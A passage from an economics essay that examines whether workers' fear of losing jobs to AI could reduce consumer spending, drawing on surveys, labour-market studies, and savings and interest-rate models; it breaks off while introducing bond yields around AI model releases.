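Cotton and colleagues' two surveys differ in how strongly they count against the Norwegian result. In one, a five-percentage-point rise in an occupation's unemployment rate would have reduced grocery spending by at most 0.7 per cent. In the other, the estimates are so imprecise that the same rise could have reduced it by 6 per cent. The researchers suggest that workers may not pay much attention to unemployment in their occupation. That might explain why the Norwegian result was different, since engineers there would almost certainly have noticed the oil price.

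People in Washington seem to have spent more cautiously in early 2025, when the US government was cutting federal jobs. Credit card spending fell more steeply in the city than in the country as a whole, according to Bank of America data covered in Axios's *Credit card use drops in D.C.* (2025). People spent less in restaurants, while spending on necessities such as groceries held up. The figures combine people who had lost their jobs with people who feared they might, so they can't show how much of the drop was due to fear.

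### Reacting to the headline

Robert Shiller worries that frightening stories can reduce spending whether or not they are accurate. *Spending Less After (Seemingly) Bad News* (Garmaise, Levi and Lustig, 2020) provides the best evidence that this can happen. It uses bank and credit card records for 9.7 million Americans from 2012 to 2018 to track what people did after the government announced their local unemployment rate.

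When the announced unemployment rate reached a 12-month high, local newspapers wrote more about unemployment. Over the next two weeks, people cut discretionary spending, such as on restaurants and travel, by 2 per cent compared with people in areas with the same economic conditions. When the rate came close to a 12-month high without reaching it, spending didn't change.

Sometimes the government later revised its figures and the 12-month high disappeared. Spending had fallen by about as much after these false highs as after real ones, which suggests that people were reacting to the announcement rather than to a worsening local economy they could see for themselves.

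One announcement still held down discretionary spending two to four months later, and the drop was close to 5 per cent after five monthly highs in a row. People also repaid less of their credit card debt and withdrew less cash, perhaps to keep money in the bank in case things got worse.

Poorer households reacted more strongly than richer ones. That doesn't fit the example of the cleaner who has no room to adjust, unless local unemployment figures make people fear for their pay next month rather than in 2032.

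Still, the amounts were small. People in the data spent an average of $329 on discretionary items every two weeks, so a 2 per cent cut comes to about $14 a month, or roughly half a per cent of the median monthly salary in the data. Even the 5 per cent cut after five bad months comes to about $36 a month. The study may understate the effect, because it compares one area with another, and a national scare would frighten people in both.

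### Applying this to AI

Almost all of this evidence concerns jobs that people might lose within a year or two. Hendren found only small and statistically insignificant cuts in food spending more than two years before a job loss. AI may threaten a career several years from now, and people can put off worrying about it. But losing a job to AI could do more lasting damage than an ordinary layoff, since a programmer whose skills have lost their value can't simply move to another software company.

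Juelsrud and Wold tried to separate the fear of losing a job from the fear of lower pay in the long run. In their model, people who might soon be unemployed put money in the bank, where they can reach it, while people who expect lower pay much later move money into shares and other investments that earn more. The engineers' bank deposits rose and their investments did not, so Juelsrud and Wold concluded that worries about long-run pay had at most a trivial effect on their saving. If the same is true of AI, the programmer's fear about her pay in six years will have little effect on her spending today. However, the test is indirect, and the engineers may have expected the oil industry to recover.

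The threat from AI is also vague, and no government office publishes a monthly figure for it. Garmaise and colleagues found that a near miss, which made no headlines, had no effect on spending. But AI might make headlines if a large company announces layoffs and blames it.

People can also become more cautious when they don't know how likely a loss is. *Ambiguous Economic News and Heterogeneity* (Corrado, Silgado-Gómez and colleagues, 2019) found that American households cut spending more after bad news about future incomes than they raised it after good news. The paper's explanation is that when people who dislike ambiguity don't know how reliable news is, they trust bad news and discount good news. Suppose the programmer thinks the chance of a pay cut is somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent. If she plans for the worst and assumes 40 per cent, her expected lifetime income falls by $90,000,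 and she spends 4.5 per cent less each year, even before she saves anything extra as a precaution. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak, because the paper inferred the news from movements in national consumption. The inferred news also closely follows consumer confidence, so the result may reflect general pessimism rather than a response to ambiguity.

The table shows roughly what a ten-point rise in the risk of losing a job would do, if the effects grow in proportion to the risk.

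| Study | What the researchers measured | Change for a ten-point rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hurd and Rohwedder | Total spending | Too small to detect |
| Hurd and Rohwedder | Clothing, personal care, eating out | Falls 1.1 to 1.4% |
| Hendren | Food | Falls 2.7% |
| Harmenberg and Öberg | Durable goods | Falls 5.6% |
| Juelsrud and Wold | Bank deposits | Rise 14 to 17% |

In the calculation at the start, worried households made up half of consumer spending and had to cut back by about 6 per cent to cancel a year's growth. If all their spending responded as food spending did in Hendren's study, their perceived risk of losing their jobs within a year would have to rise by about 22 percentage points to cause that cut. The Norwegian result implies that a much smaller rise would be enough. A ten-point rise would add about $5,000 a year to each engineer's deposits, which is about 6 per cent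 of the spending of a household that spends $80,000 a year, although the engineers faced a rise of only about five points. On Hurd and Rohwedder's figures, even a 40-point rise would not cut spending on clothing by 6 per cent.

Workers in the survey that Hendren used already put their chance of losing their jobs at 15.7 per cent on average, but only about 3 per cent lost them. A 22-point rise would take the average to nearly 38 per cent, and those workers would have to expect to lose their jobs within 12 months, not at some point in the next decade.

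## What workers expect from AI and whether they save more

American workers report modest fear of AI, but enough to matter. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers how likely they were to lose their jobs within two years because of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The average answer was 20 per cent, or roughly 10 per cent a year.

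If this fear were entirely new, every household shared it, and all spending responded as food spending did in Hendren's study, consumers would spend 2.7 per cent less. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of output, so this would take roughly 1.8 per cent off output, slightly less than the 2 per cent growth in the earlier example. These assumptions exaggerate the effect, since many households have no worker and the fear has probably built up over several years. Still, if people believed the 20 per cent figure and acted on it, the economy would slow noticeably.

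### How far to trust the 20 per cent

The survey covered 25,146 people in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, but many of them weren't asked about losing their jobs. The first wave didn't include the question, the next four included it only for people who used generative AI at work, and the last included it for everyone. The averages for all workers and for people who didn't use AI at work (18 per cent) therefore come from a single wave and can't show whether fear was rising. Among people who did use AI at work, the average was 25 per cent.

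Few people gave an answer close to the average. More than half of the non-users and 40 per cent of the users put their risk below 5 per cent, while one user in ten put it above 50 per cent. If people this worried account for a tenth of consumer spending, they would have to cut their spending by 30 per cent to reduce output by 2 per cent and cancel a year's growth on their own.

Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21 per cent on average, against 16 per cent in less exposed ones. People who used AI for an extra ten hours a week put their risk 3.2 percentage points higher, even when Hartley and colleagues compared people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. About 49 per cent of the less fearful users used AI for help with writing, against 34 per cent of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics.

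Hartley and colleagues think workers become afraid when they watch AI do a central part of their job. If so, fear will spread as more people use AI, and calmer newspaper coverage would reduce it less than Shiller implies in his essay.

The 20 per cent also looks high next to workers' expectations of losing their jobs for any reason. In 2024, workers in a New York Fed survey put their chance of losing their job within a year at 13 per cent on average. That comes to about 24 per cent over two years, so AI alone would account for most of the job loss people expect. Either workers became much more worried between 2024 and 2026, or people give higher numbers when a question names a particular threat.

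General worry about jobs has risen only modestly in surveys, which points to the second explanation. The share of American adults concerned about finding or keeping a job rose from 37 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in October 2025, according to a Federal Reserve survey covered in Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* (2026). In the euro area, employed people put their chance of losing their job at 8.8 per cent in spring 2026, up from 8.2 per cent, according to a European Central Bank survey covered in Cyprus Mail's *Consumer inflation perceptions jump while growth outlook weakens* (2026).

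### Their own jobs and other people's

Fewer workers appear worried when they are asked a different kind of question. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) uses a survey of about 1,300 American household heads, run in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Workers rated their worry about losing their own job to AI on a five-point scale. The share who chose 4 or 5 rose from 5 per cent to just over 10 per cent.

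Far more of them, 60 per cent, expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. The gap was widest in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 65 per cent expected cuts in their industry and only 3 per cent worried about their own jobs. The Philadelphia Fed found a similar split when it surveyed 2,632 employed adults around the start of 2026. About 63 per cent agreed that AI was affecting the job market, but only 27 per cent that it was affecting their own job and career. Some of that 27 per cent may have meant that AI was helping them.

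For the first premise, the 10 per cent who feel personally threatened matter more than the 60 per cent. However, people can expect AI to make them poorer without expecting to lose their jobs to it. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* found that in December 2024 about 21 per cent expected AI to worsen their finances within one to five years, while only 5 per cent were worried about losing their jobs to it. By December 2025, 18 per cent of workers feared losing their job or earning less because of AI, or were thinking of leaving a job they could not adapt to AI, up from about 11 per cent a year earlier.

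Workers' worry about their jobs rose especially sharply among the most educated. No one with a doctorate or professional degree reported this worry in 2024, but a year later 14 per cent of those with doctorates and 11 per cent of those with professional degrees did. These groups are small in the survey, so the exact figures are imprecise. The increase still matters for spending, because highly educated workers tend to earn more and have more room to cut back.

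Some workers expect AI to help them. The Boston Fed researchers asked workers who had come across AI whether it had made them more productive. After allowing for differences such as age and income, only about 6 per cent of those who strongly agreed were worried about their jobs, compared with 21 per cent of those in the middle. The figure was also about 6 per cent for those who strongly disagreed, probably because AI had hardly touched their work. Those who strongly agreed were also the most likely to plan to ask for a raise. One would expect them to spend more in anticipation of higher pay, but they made up only 6 per cent of the workers asked.

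### Whether the jobs are already disappearing

Most studies so far have found no large job losses from AI across the whole economy, so this fear seems to be mostly about automation that hasn't happened yet.

Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with more and less AI exposure before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In occupations where the exposure scores predicted ten percentage points more AI use, job postings fell by 2.7 per cent relative to other occupations, and workers' monthly chance of becoming unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero.

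The estimates still can't rule out an 8 per cent fall in postings, or a rise of 0.37 percentage points in a monthly unemployment risk that is normally about 1.1 per cent. Using a different exposure score, from the AI company Anthropic, the researchers found a statistically significant 11 per cent fall in postings. They give this result less weight because the score reflects how people already use AI, and struggling firms may push their staff to use it more.

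Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out", a stronger claim than their data support. The postings data end in February 2025 and the job-loss data in November 2025, but the workers surveyed in March 2026 were predicting the following two years. Their predictions may well be wrong, but we can't tell from earlier data.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used more recent payroll records from the company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. Total employment at the firms covered had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it had grown by about 4 per cent, which is slightly slower but far from mass displacement.

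Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is now 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. This gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and less from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

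Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations predates ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also questions the timing. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, and it is largest where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, which high interest rates or remote work would not explain.

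*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, by Ahn and Carollo (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, also finds weaker hiring. It reports that since chatbots like ChatGPT arrived, the chances of finding work have fallen more for unemployed people from occupations and industries with a lot of AI than for other unemployed people. The chance of losing a job changed by about the same amount for both groups. Ahn and Carollo estimate that the weaker hiring has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains even when spending is strong enough, by about 0.2 percentage points, though with a lot of uncertainty.

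Slower hiring gives the programmer a reason to save even if her job is as safe as it was in 2022. If she lost it, she would probably be out of work for longer, so she could lose more income.

### Worried workers expect to save less

The best direct test of whether workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would save more comes from the same Boston Fed survey. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) examined whether workers expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. Those worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points *more* likely to expect this than those who weren't, which is the opposite of what the theory of precautionary saving predicts.

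That comparison controls for age, income, education, occupation, industry, state and AI use at work, among other things. It also controls for whether people had already saved less in the current year than in the previous one, so the result doesn't simply come from people whose finances were already getting worse.

The proportion of workers in general who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings also grew, from 11 per cent in December 2024 to 21 per cent a year later. Even with 8 points added to that, most worried workers did not expect their saving rate to fall. The researchers recorded only whether people expected a lower rate, so we don't know how many of the worried workers planned to save more.

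There are several possible explanations for the result, and they have different implications for the claim that fear could cause a recession.

People can't save more if prices have used up the money they would have saved. In 2025, about 41 per cent of workers said they could not afford the same goods and services as the year before. Of these, 35 per cent expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11 per cent of those who could keep up. In the Boston Fed study, accounting for affordability made the effect of AI worry slightly smaller and less certain but did not eliminate it.

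The two worries seem to reinforce each other. Among workers with no fear of AI, those who could afford less were 13 percentage points more likely to expect a lower saving rate than those who could keep up. For people with both problems, the difference was nearly twice as large. These workers might want to save more but be unable to, like the cleaner with no room to adjust.

But lack of money is unlikely to be the full explanation. Among the worried workers, 51 per cent held at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 44 per cent of all workers. Only about 20 per cent of workers in highly exposed jobs live in lower-income households, according to the San Francisco Fed's *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (2025).

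**Workers may have expected to lose their jobs soon.** Someone who expects to be out of work by summer will plan to live on her savings, so she will expect her saving rate to fall. That would be consistent with precautionary saving, since she built up the savings for this purpose. A worried worker who had saved unusually hard in 2025 might also expect to save less in 2026 because she had already saved enough. The survey asked about next year compared with this year, so its results can't distinguish either kind of worker from those who never saved as a precaution.

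**They planned to invest instead.** The researchers counted saving separately from investing, so a worker who bought shares instead of adding to her bank account would have a lower saving rate. This could matter a lot for AI, because in Juelsrud and Wold's model, people who fear lower pay far in the future invest money instead of putting it in the bank. JPMorganChase had a similar problem in its 2025 study of 4.7 million households. Bank balances looked low, but people could have been moving money elsewhere, so its researchers also counted transfers to investment accounts.

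**The result may be partly chance.** Only 116 of the 1,356 responses came from workers who were worried about AI, so an eight-point difference is about nine people. If the true share were 20%, an estimate from a random sample of that size would often be off by as much as six points in either direction.

Splitting the group further makes the numbers even less reliable. The effect appeared mainly among men and workers over 45, while worried women were no more likely than unworried women to expect a lower saving rate. In the 2024 survey, worried workers were about 15 points more likely than unworried ones to expect to save less. In 2025, when more people were worried, the difference was only about 5 points, because unworried workers had become more pessimistic too.

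Affordability is the best supported of these explanations, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The survey can't test the explanations about timing and investment.

### Why a lower saving rate need not mean more spending

People who save less are spending more only if their income stays the same and they do not invest the difference, so the result is not necessarily good news for demand. The table shows three ways the saving rate could fall the following year for a household that takes home $60,000 and saves a tenth of it.

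| | Income after tax | Spending | Bank saving | Investments | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $60,000 | $54,000 | $6,000 | $0 | 10% |
| Next year, if income falls | $50,000 | $47,500 | $2,500 | $0 | 5% |
| Next year, if prices rise 4% | $60,000 | $55,500 | $4,500 | $0 | 7.5% |
| Next year, if it buys shares | $60,000 | $53,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | 5% |

If income falls, the household spends 12 per cent less even though it halves its saving rate. If prices rise, it spends more dollars but buys about 1 per cent fewer goods. If it buys shares, it spends less because it saves more in total, though not in the bank.

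The Boston Fed result therefore counts against the simplest version of the recession claim, in which workers who fear automation plan to save more of their pay. It provides very little evidence about whether they will buy less.

*Threats of AI*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, by contrast, found evidence of more saving in Luxembourg. Surveyed workers who saw more risk from AI and other advanced technology paid more into voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from groups of workers who tend to have less stable jobs. The two results may be compatible, because the Boston Fed researchers might have counted pension contributions as investing rather than saving. Pension money is also a poor reserve for someone who may lose their job next year, which suggests that the Luxembourg workers were thinking about the longer term.

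A broader European survey supports the standard theory but does not single out AI. *Consumption and saving amid uncertainty* (Dimou, Dossche and colleagues, 2026) found that euro area households that were more uncertain about their finances saved more and spent less on both durable goods and everyday items.

### Telling people that AI will replace more jobs

Worried and unworried workers differ in many ways that a survey can't capture. An experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information to change their beliefs. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) ran one in May and June 2024 for *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*. They told some full-time employees in the United States and Japan that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14 per cent of current jobs, and told others that the figure was 47 per cent. The main analysis covers 2,399 Americans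 and 1,726 Japanese.

Hearing the figures changed people's forecasts only slightly. Americans raised their ten-year forecast by about 0.07 points for each percentage point by which the figure exceeded their own forecast. Hearing 47 per cent instead of 14 therefore raised their forecast by only about 2 points on average. In Japan, the increase was 3 to 4 points. Nearly half the Americans did not change their ten-year forecast. A single alarming statistic seems to frighten people only slightly, though months of similar headlines could have a larger effect.

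Americans who came to expect more replacement by AI also expected less demand for their own work within a year. This effect was clearest among those with degrees. Their forecasts for economic growth and inflation did not change measurably. In Japan, people expected somewhat higher inflation and became more willing to use AI at work. Because beliefs moved so little, the estimates of their effects are imprecise.

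Aoki and colleagues asked about prices, investment, wages and people's willingness to learn about and use AI, but not whether anyone planned to spend less or save more, so their experiment does not test the second premise. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh studied American workers who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI, looking mainly at their political views and plans for work. The more fearful workers were more likely to want to join a union, retrain or change occupation. These are also ways to prepare for losing a job, and they may partly replace saving.

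### Spending and bank accounts in 2026

Actual spending is better evidence than survey answers, and American consumers as a whole kept spending. Merrill's *Inside the American wallet* (2026), published in July, describes them as resilient despite rising inflation and worries about AI and jobs. Higher-income households had raised their spending faster than others, though the gap had begun to narrow.

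The labour market also held up. Bank of America Institute's *The Institute Employment Report* (2026) estimated from Bank of America customers' accounts that payrolls were growing by 2 per cent a year in July 2026, and found that few customers were receiving unemployment benefits. In September, the Institute reported that demand for workers was not consistently weaker in the industries using AI most.

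These figures make it unlikely that fear of AI had caused a large drop in total spending by the summer of 2026. They can't rule out a smaller cut by exposed workers, because other people's spending could have offset it. Figures broken down by income could also miss such a cut, because income is only a rough guide to who is exposed. A well-paid lawyer may have cut back because of AI while an equally well-paid surgeon spent more because his shares had gone up, and both would be counted in the same high-income group.

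No published study has compared the actual spending, bank balances or saving rates of workers with high and low AI exposure whose pay has not changed, and no one has shown that people who became more worried about AI then spent less than similar people whose worry did not increase. The most direct US evidence on whether fear of AI makes people save more is still what 116 worried workers said they expected to do.

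The missing study could use an existing method. Banks already record the pay that enters their customers' accounts and the money that leaves. If researchers could add each customer's occupation, they could compare how much programmers and translators save with how much nurses and electricians on similar incomes save, much as Juelsrud and Wold compared Norwegian engineers with other workers.

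## When wages are expected to fall and capital income to rise

Even if such a study found that programmers were saving more, total consumer spending could still rise. When software takes over a programmer's work, the money that used to pay her goes to somebody else, such as her employer's shareholders or the company that owns the software. Like the programmer, they can respond before their income changes, in their case by spending more. Total consumer spending falls only if workers cut their spending by more than these people raise theirs.

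### Workers on 60, owners on 40

Suppose an economy lasts for two equal periods, now and later, and savings earn no interest. The economy produces 100 now, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40. Everyone then learns that AI will raise output to 110 later and shift income towards owners, so that each group will earn 55.

Workers can expect an income of 115 over the two periods. If they spread their spending evenly, they spend 57.5 now, which is 2.5 less than before the news. Owners can expect 95, so they could spend 47.5 now, or 7.5 more than before. If both groups do this, total spending rises by 5. It falls only if owners increase their spending by less than 2.5, a third of the 7.5 they could add.

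The answer changes with the size of the gains and how people split them. If later output is Y and workers receive a share s of it, workers cut their spending now by (60 − sY)/2, and owners can raise theirs by ((1 − s)Y − 40)/2. To keep total spending level, owners have to spend this fraction of their possible increase:

(60 − sY) / ((1 − s)Y − 40)

| Later output | Workers' later share | Change in workers' spending now | Possible rise in owners' spending now | Total falls if owners spend less than |
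|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | −5 | +5 | 100% of the rise |
| 105 | 50% | −3.75 | +6.25 | 60% |
| 110 | 55% | +0.25 | +4.75 | Total rises anyway |
| 110 | 50% | −2.5 | +7.5 | 33% |
| 110 | 40% | −8 | +13 | 62% |
| 130 | 50% | +2.5 | +12.5 | Total rises anyway |
| 130 | 40% | −4 | +19 | 21% |

Workers cut their spending only if they expect to earn less in the future than the 60 they earn now. If output grows by 10 per cent, their share has to fall from 60 per cent to below 54.5 per cent for that to happen. If output grows by 30 per cent, it has to fall below 46.2 per cent. Spending therefore falls most when people expect a technology that replaces many workers but adds little to output.

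Real workers won't respond exactly as the example assumes. If half of workers' spending comes from people who live hand to mouth and don't cut back, the cut is 1.25, and owners have to spend a sixth of their possible increase to make up for it. If precautionary saving instead doubles the example's cut to 5, owners have to spend two-thirds.

The example also shows what should happen to interest rates. When both groups try to smooth their spending, they want to buy 105 from an economy that makes 100. Together they want to borrow more than they want to save, so the interest rate rises. If satisfaction from spending is logarithmic, as in the earlier household example, a rate of 10 per cent between the two periods brings total spending back to 100. If owners instead keep spending 40 whatever happens, the rate has to fall to about −8 per cent for workers to spend their full 60. If each period lasts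 ten years, these rates are about 1 per cent and −0.9 per cent a year.

### How much owners would spend

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that several studies have found that wealthy households spend a smaller share of their income or wealth than other people do. But the share that matters here is how much owners would spend now out of an *extra* dollar they expect to receive later. A shareholder who earns $1 million a year and spends only $300,000 might still buy a boat when her shares go up. She could sell some of the shares to pay for it, so she wouldn't need to borrow against her future profits.

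The economist Alex Imas, who told the parable of the fish and coconuts, assumes in his model that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. With those figures, workers in the 60/40 example cut their spending by 2.25 and owners raise theirs by 1.5, so total spending falls by 0.75. But this result is sensitive to the assumption about owners, and Imas chose his numbers to illustrate a point. If owners spent 30 cents instead of 20, total spending would not fall.

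Spending in 2026 suggests that owners of capital aren't saving all their gains. Higher-income Americans had been raising their spending faster than others. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) lists consumption driven by rising wealth among the forces pushing interest rates up. Neither piece of evidence separates spending based on the profits people expect from AI from spending based on profits companies have already made.

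The best-known argument that high-saving owners weaken demand is Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi's theory of "indebted demand", in which borrowers spend more of each extra dollar than savers do. When income moves towards the rich, they save much of it, and someone else has to borrow or invest those savings. A shareholder's savings might fund a cleaner's car loan, for example, which keeps spending up this year. But the cleaner then owes the shareholder interest, so she has less to spend each year until she pays off the loan.

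Workers who expect lower pay are less likely to borrow the owners' extra savings. They are unlikely to take out bigger car loans, and banks that share their expectations may not offer them. The savings would then have to go into investment or government debt, or interest rates would have to fall far enough for more confident people to borrow more.

### Imas's shrinking economy

In Imas's simplest model, people spend a baseline amount whatever they earn, plus a fraction of their income. Total output is the baseline divided by one minus the average fraction. Before automation, workers get 60 per cent of income and spend a fraction of 0.9, while capital owners get 40 per cent and spend a fraction of 0.2. The average fraction, weighted by income, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With a baseline of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100.

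Advanced AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. Cheaper goods raise the baseline only to about 40, because people already have most of what they want. The average fraction falls to 0.235. Output therefore falls by nearly half, to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

Even a much smaller shift sharply reduces output in this model. If the workers' share fell only to 50 per cent, as in the 60/40 example, and the baseline still rose to 40, output would drop to about 89. This is a reason to be cautious about the model, since the labour share could plausibly move by a few points without causing a depression. The drop is so large because the model assumes that none of the owners' savings fund investment.

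Imas drops this assumption in a second version. Before automation, investment is 15 per cent of output. Afterwards, owners save so much that investment would have to exceed 50 per cent to keep output at 100. Firms would invest that much only if interest rates fell very far. If rates can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. For that to happen, workers' share of income would have to collapse, owners would have to run out of things they want to buy, and governments would have to do nothing in response. He thinks all three are unlikely to happen together, and notes that people keep finding new things to buy, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. But he thinks the same forces could slow growth.

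His model is also about a later stage. Before the automation happens, workers still receive their 60 and spend most of it, so the average fraction of income spent is still 0.62. Only the cuts they make in advance can weaken demand. In the calculation above, those cuts and the owners' extra spending left a shortfall of 0.75. If the shortfall spread through other people's incomes at the rate Imas assumes, output would fall by about 2 (0.75/0.38), which would cancel the year's growth in the example at the start. That is a large effect, but the calculation assumes that investment and interest rates don't respond.

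Investment might rise strongly, because owners who don't want to consume more can still buy servers and robots, and the firms that build them have to hire people and order parts. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when the savings from capital and AI systems would be enough to pay for further automation without any savings from workers. Beyond this point, which they call "breakaway", the owners' saving keeps automation going, whereas the machines in Imas's parable sit idle. Their model is mainly about whether there is enough saving, though, and doesn't show that firms would want to invest all of it while customers were cutting back.

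Saving too little can also do harm. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which durable software gradually makes programmers redundant. Young workers earn less and therefore save less, which leaves the economy with fewer buildings and machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below where it started, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent. If people in the model save much more of their income, they end up permanently better off. The programmer's saving might cost a car dealer his bonus this year, but in a model like this it would help keep later workers' wages up.

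### A race to save

The discussion so far has assumed that people can't influence who gets the income from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) instead assumes that people get a larger share if they are richer when the technology arrives, which gives everyone a strong reason to save.

All households in his model start out the same, with equal wages, equal wealth and the same beliefs about when AI might arrive. When it does, AI takes over all human work, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 per cent a year to 30 per cent. The wages people used to earn now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share is proportional to

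(its wealth / average wealth)^λ

where λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same share. If λ is 1, which is Maresca's main case, a household that is 10 per cent richer than the others gets 10 per cent more.

Suppose 100 households have $100,000 each, and AI will replace their jobs and bring in $5 million a year, divided among them in proportion to their wealth. If they stay equally rich, each will get $50,000 a year. But if one household saves an extra $10,000, it will get almost $55,000. The extra saving therefore brings in nearly $5,000 a year once AI arrives, on top of its normal return, and mostly at the other households' expense.

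The neighbours have the same reason to save more. If every household saves an extra $10,000, they are all equally rich again and each gets $50,000, so each has given up $10,000 of spending without becoming richer than the others. Maresca compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, because each household gains by saving more, whatever the others do, yet all of them would be happier if they could agree to stop.

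Interest rates rise sharply in this model, even though one would expect so much saving to lower them. Only capital, such as machines and buildings, counts towards a household's share of AI, while bonds do not. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, every household would want to borrow to buy capital, and none would want to lend. The rate has to rise until households no longer gain by borrowing to increase their share.

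Maresca ran the model with two sets of forecasts of when AI will arrive. One came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has studied AI timelines, and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose forecasts give a higher probability to an early arrival.

| Interest rate in the first year | Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-year rate, no race (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| One-year rate, with race (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
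| 30-year rate, no race (λ = 0) | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 30-year rate, with race (λ = 1) | 12.22% | 12.47% |

Making wealth matter even more has little further effect. With λ at 4, the one-year rate is 10.87 per cent under Cotra's forecast and 18.51 per cent under the Metaculus forecast.

The race also leads households to save more rather than less, starting at about 80 per cent of output. Without it, they save less because they expect to be much richer, and for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces by letting its capital run down.

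In the real world, most shops would close if people consumed only a fifth of output. This causes no recession in Maresca's model because the model has a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital, so whatever they don't consume immediately becomes investment. Wages and prices adjust so that firms employ everyone, and total spending always matches what the economy can produce. In Keynes's example, by contrast, when someone decides not to buy dinner, the cook loses business and no one invests more to make up for it. Maresca's model therefore gives a reason why people might consume much less, but it doesn't include a way for their saving to cause unemployment.

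The extra capital would eventually raise consumption above its normal level even if AI never arrived, according to a forum post about the paper *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*.

Maresca calls the 80 per cent figure extreme and expects real households to respond much less. He also notes that most people probably don't share the forecasters' beliefs about AI. Many couldn't invest more even if they wanted to, because they have nothing left at the end of the month. The Boston Fed found that worried workers expected to save less, which doesn't seem to fit a rush to invest, though its survey could have missed people who were buying shares to get a stake in AI.

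### Growth expectations and interest rates

Because markets set interest rates every day, economists have used them to look for signs of what people expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, the interest rate is 2 per cent when growth is 1 per cent, and 31 per cent when growth is 30 per cent. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. A serious risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people would save less for a future they might not live to see.

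To check the formula, the researchers compared ten-year real interest rates with forecasters' growth expectations, using data from up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the movement in rates.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

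The formula above treats everyone as one average person, so it leaves out the risk to individual incomes, which matters more for the programmer. Chow and colleagues also give a version in which people can't insure themselves against losing income. It subtracts a term for the risk facing whoever most wants to save. Growth still raises the interest rate, but greater risk to individual incomes lowers it. If AI makes the country richer and the programmer's job less safe, interest rates could rise or fall.

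Maresca has since built a model in which the interest rate on safe assets falls instead of rising. According to the paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, and the extra return that investors get for holding shares widens from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds miss out or see their wages fall. Because this second group expects to be poorer, they buy more bonds, which pushes the rate down.

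The same economist has therefore shown that expecting AI could send interest rates to 16 per cent or to nearly zero, depending on who gains and what they must own to gain. This makes it hard to infer a single belief about AI from the level of interest rates.

### What bonds do when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. A bond's yield is the return investors get from holding it until it matures, and it falls when greater demand pushes up the bond's price.

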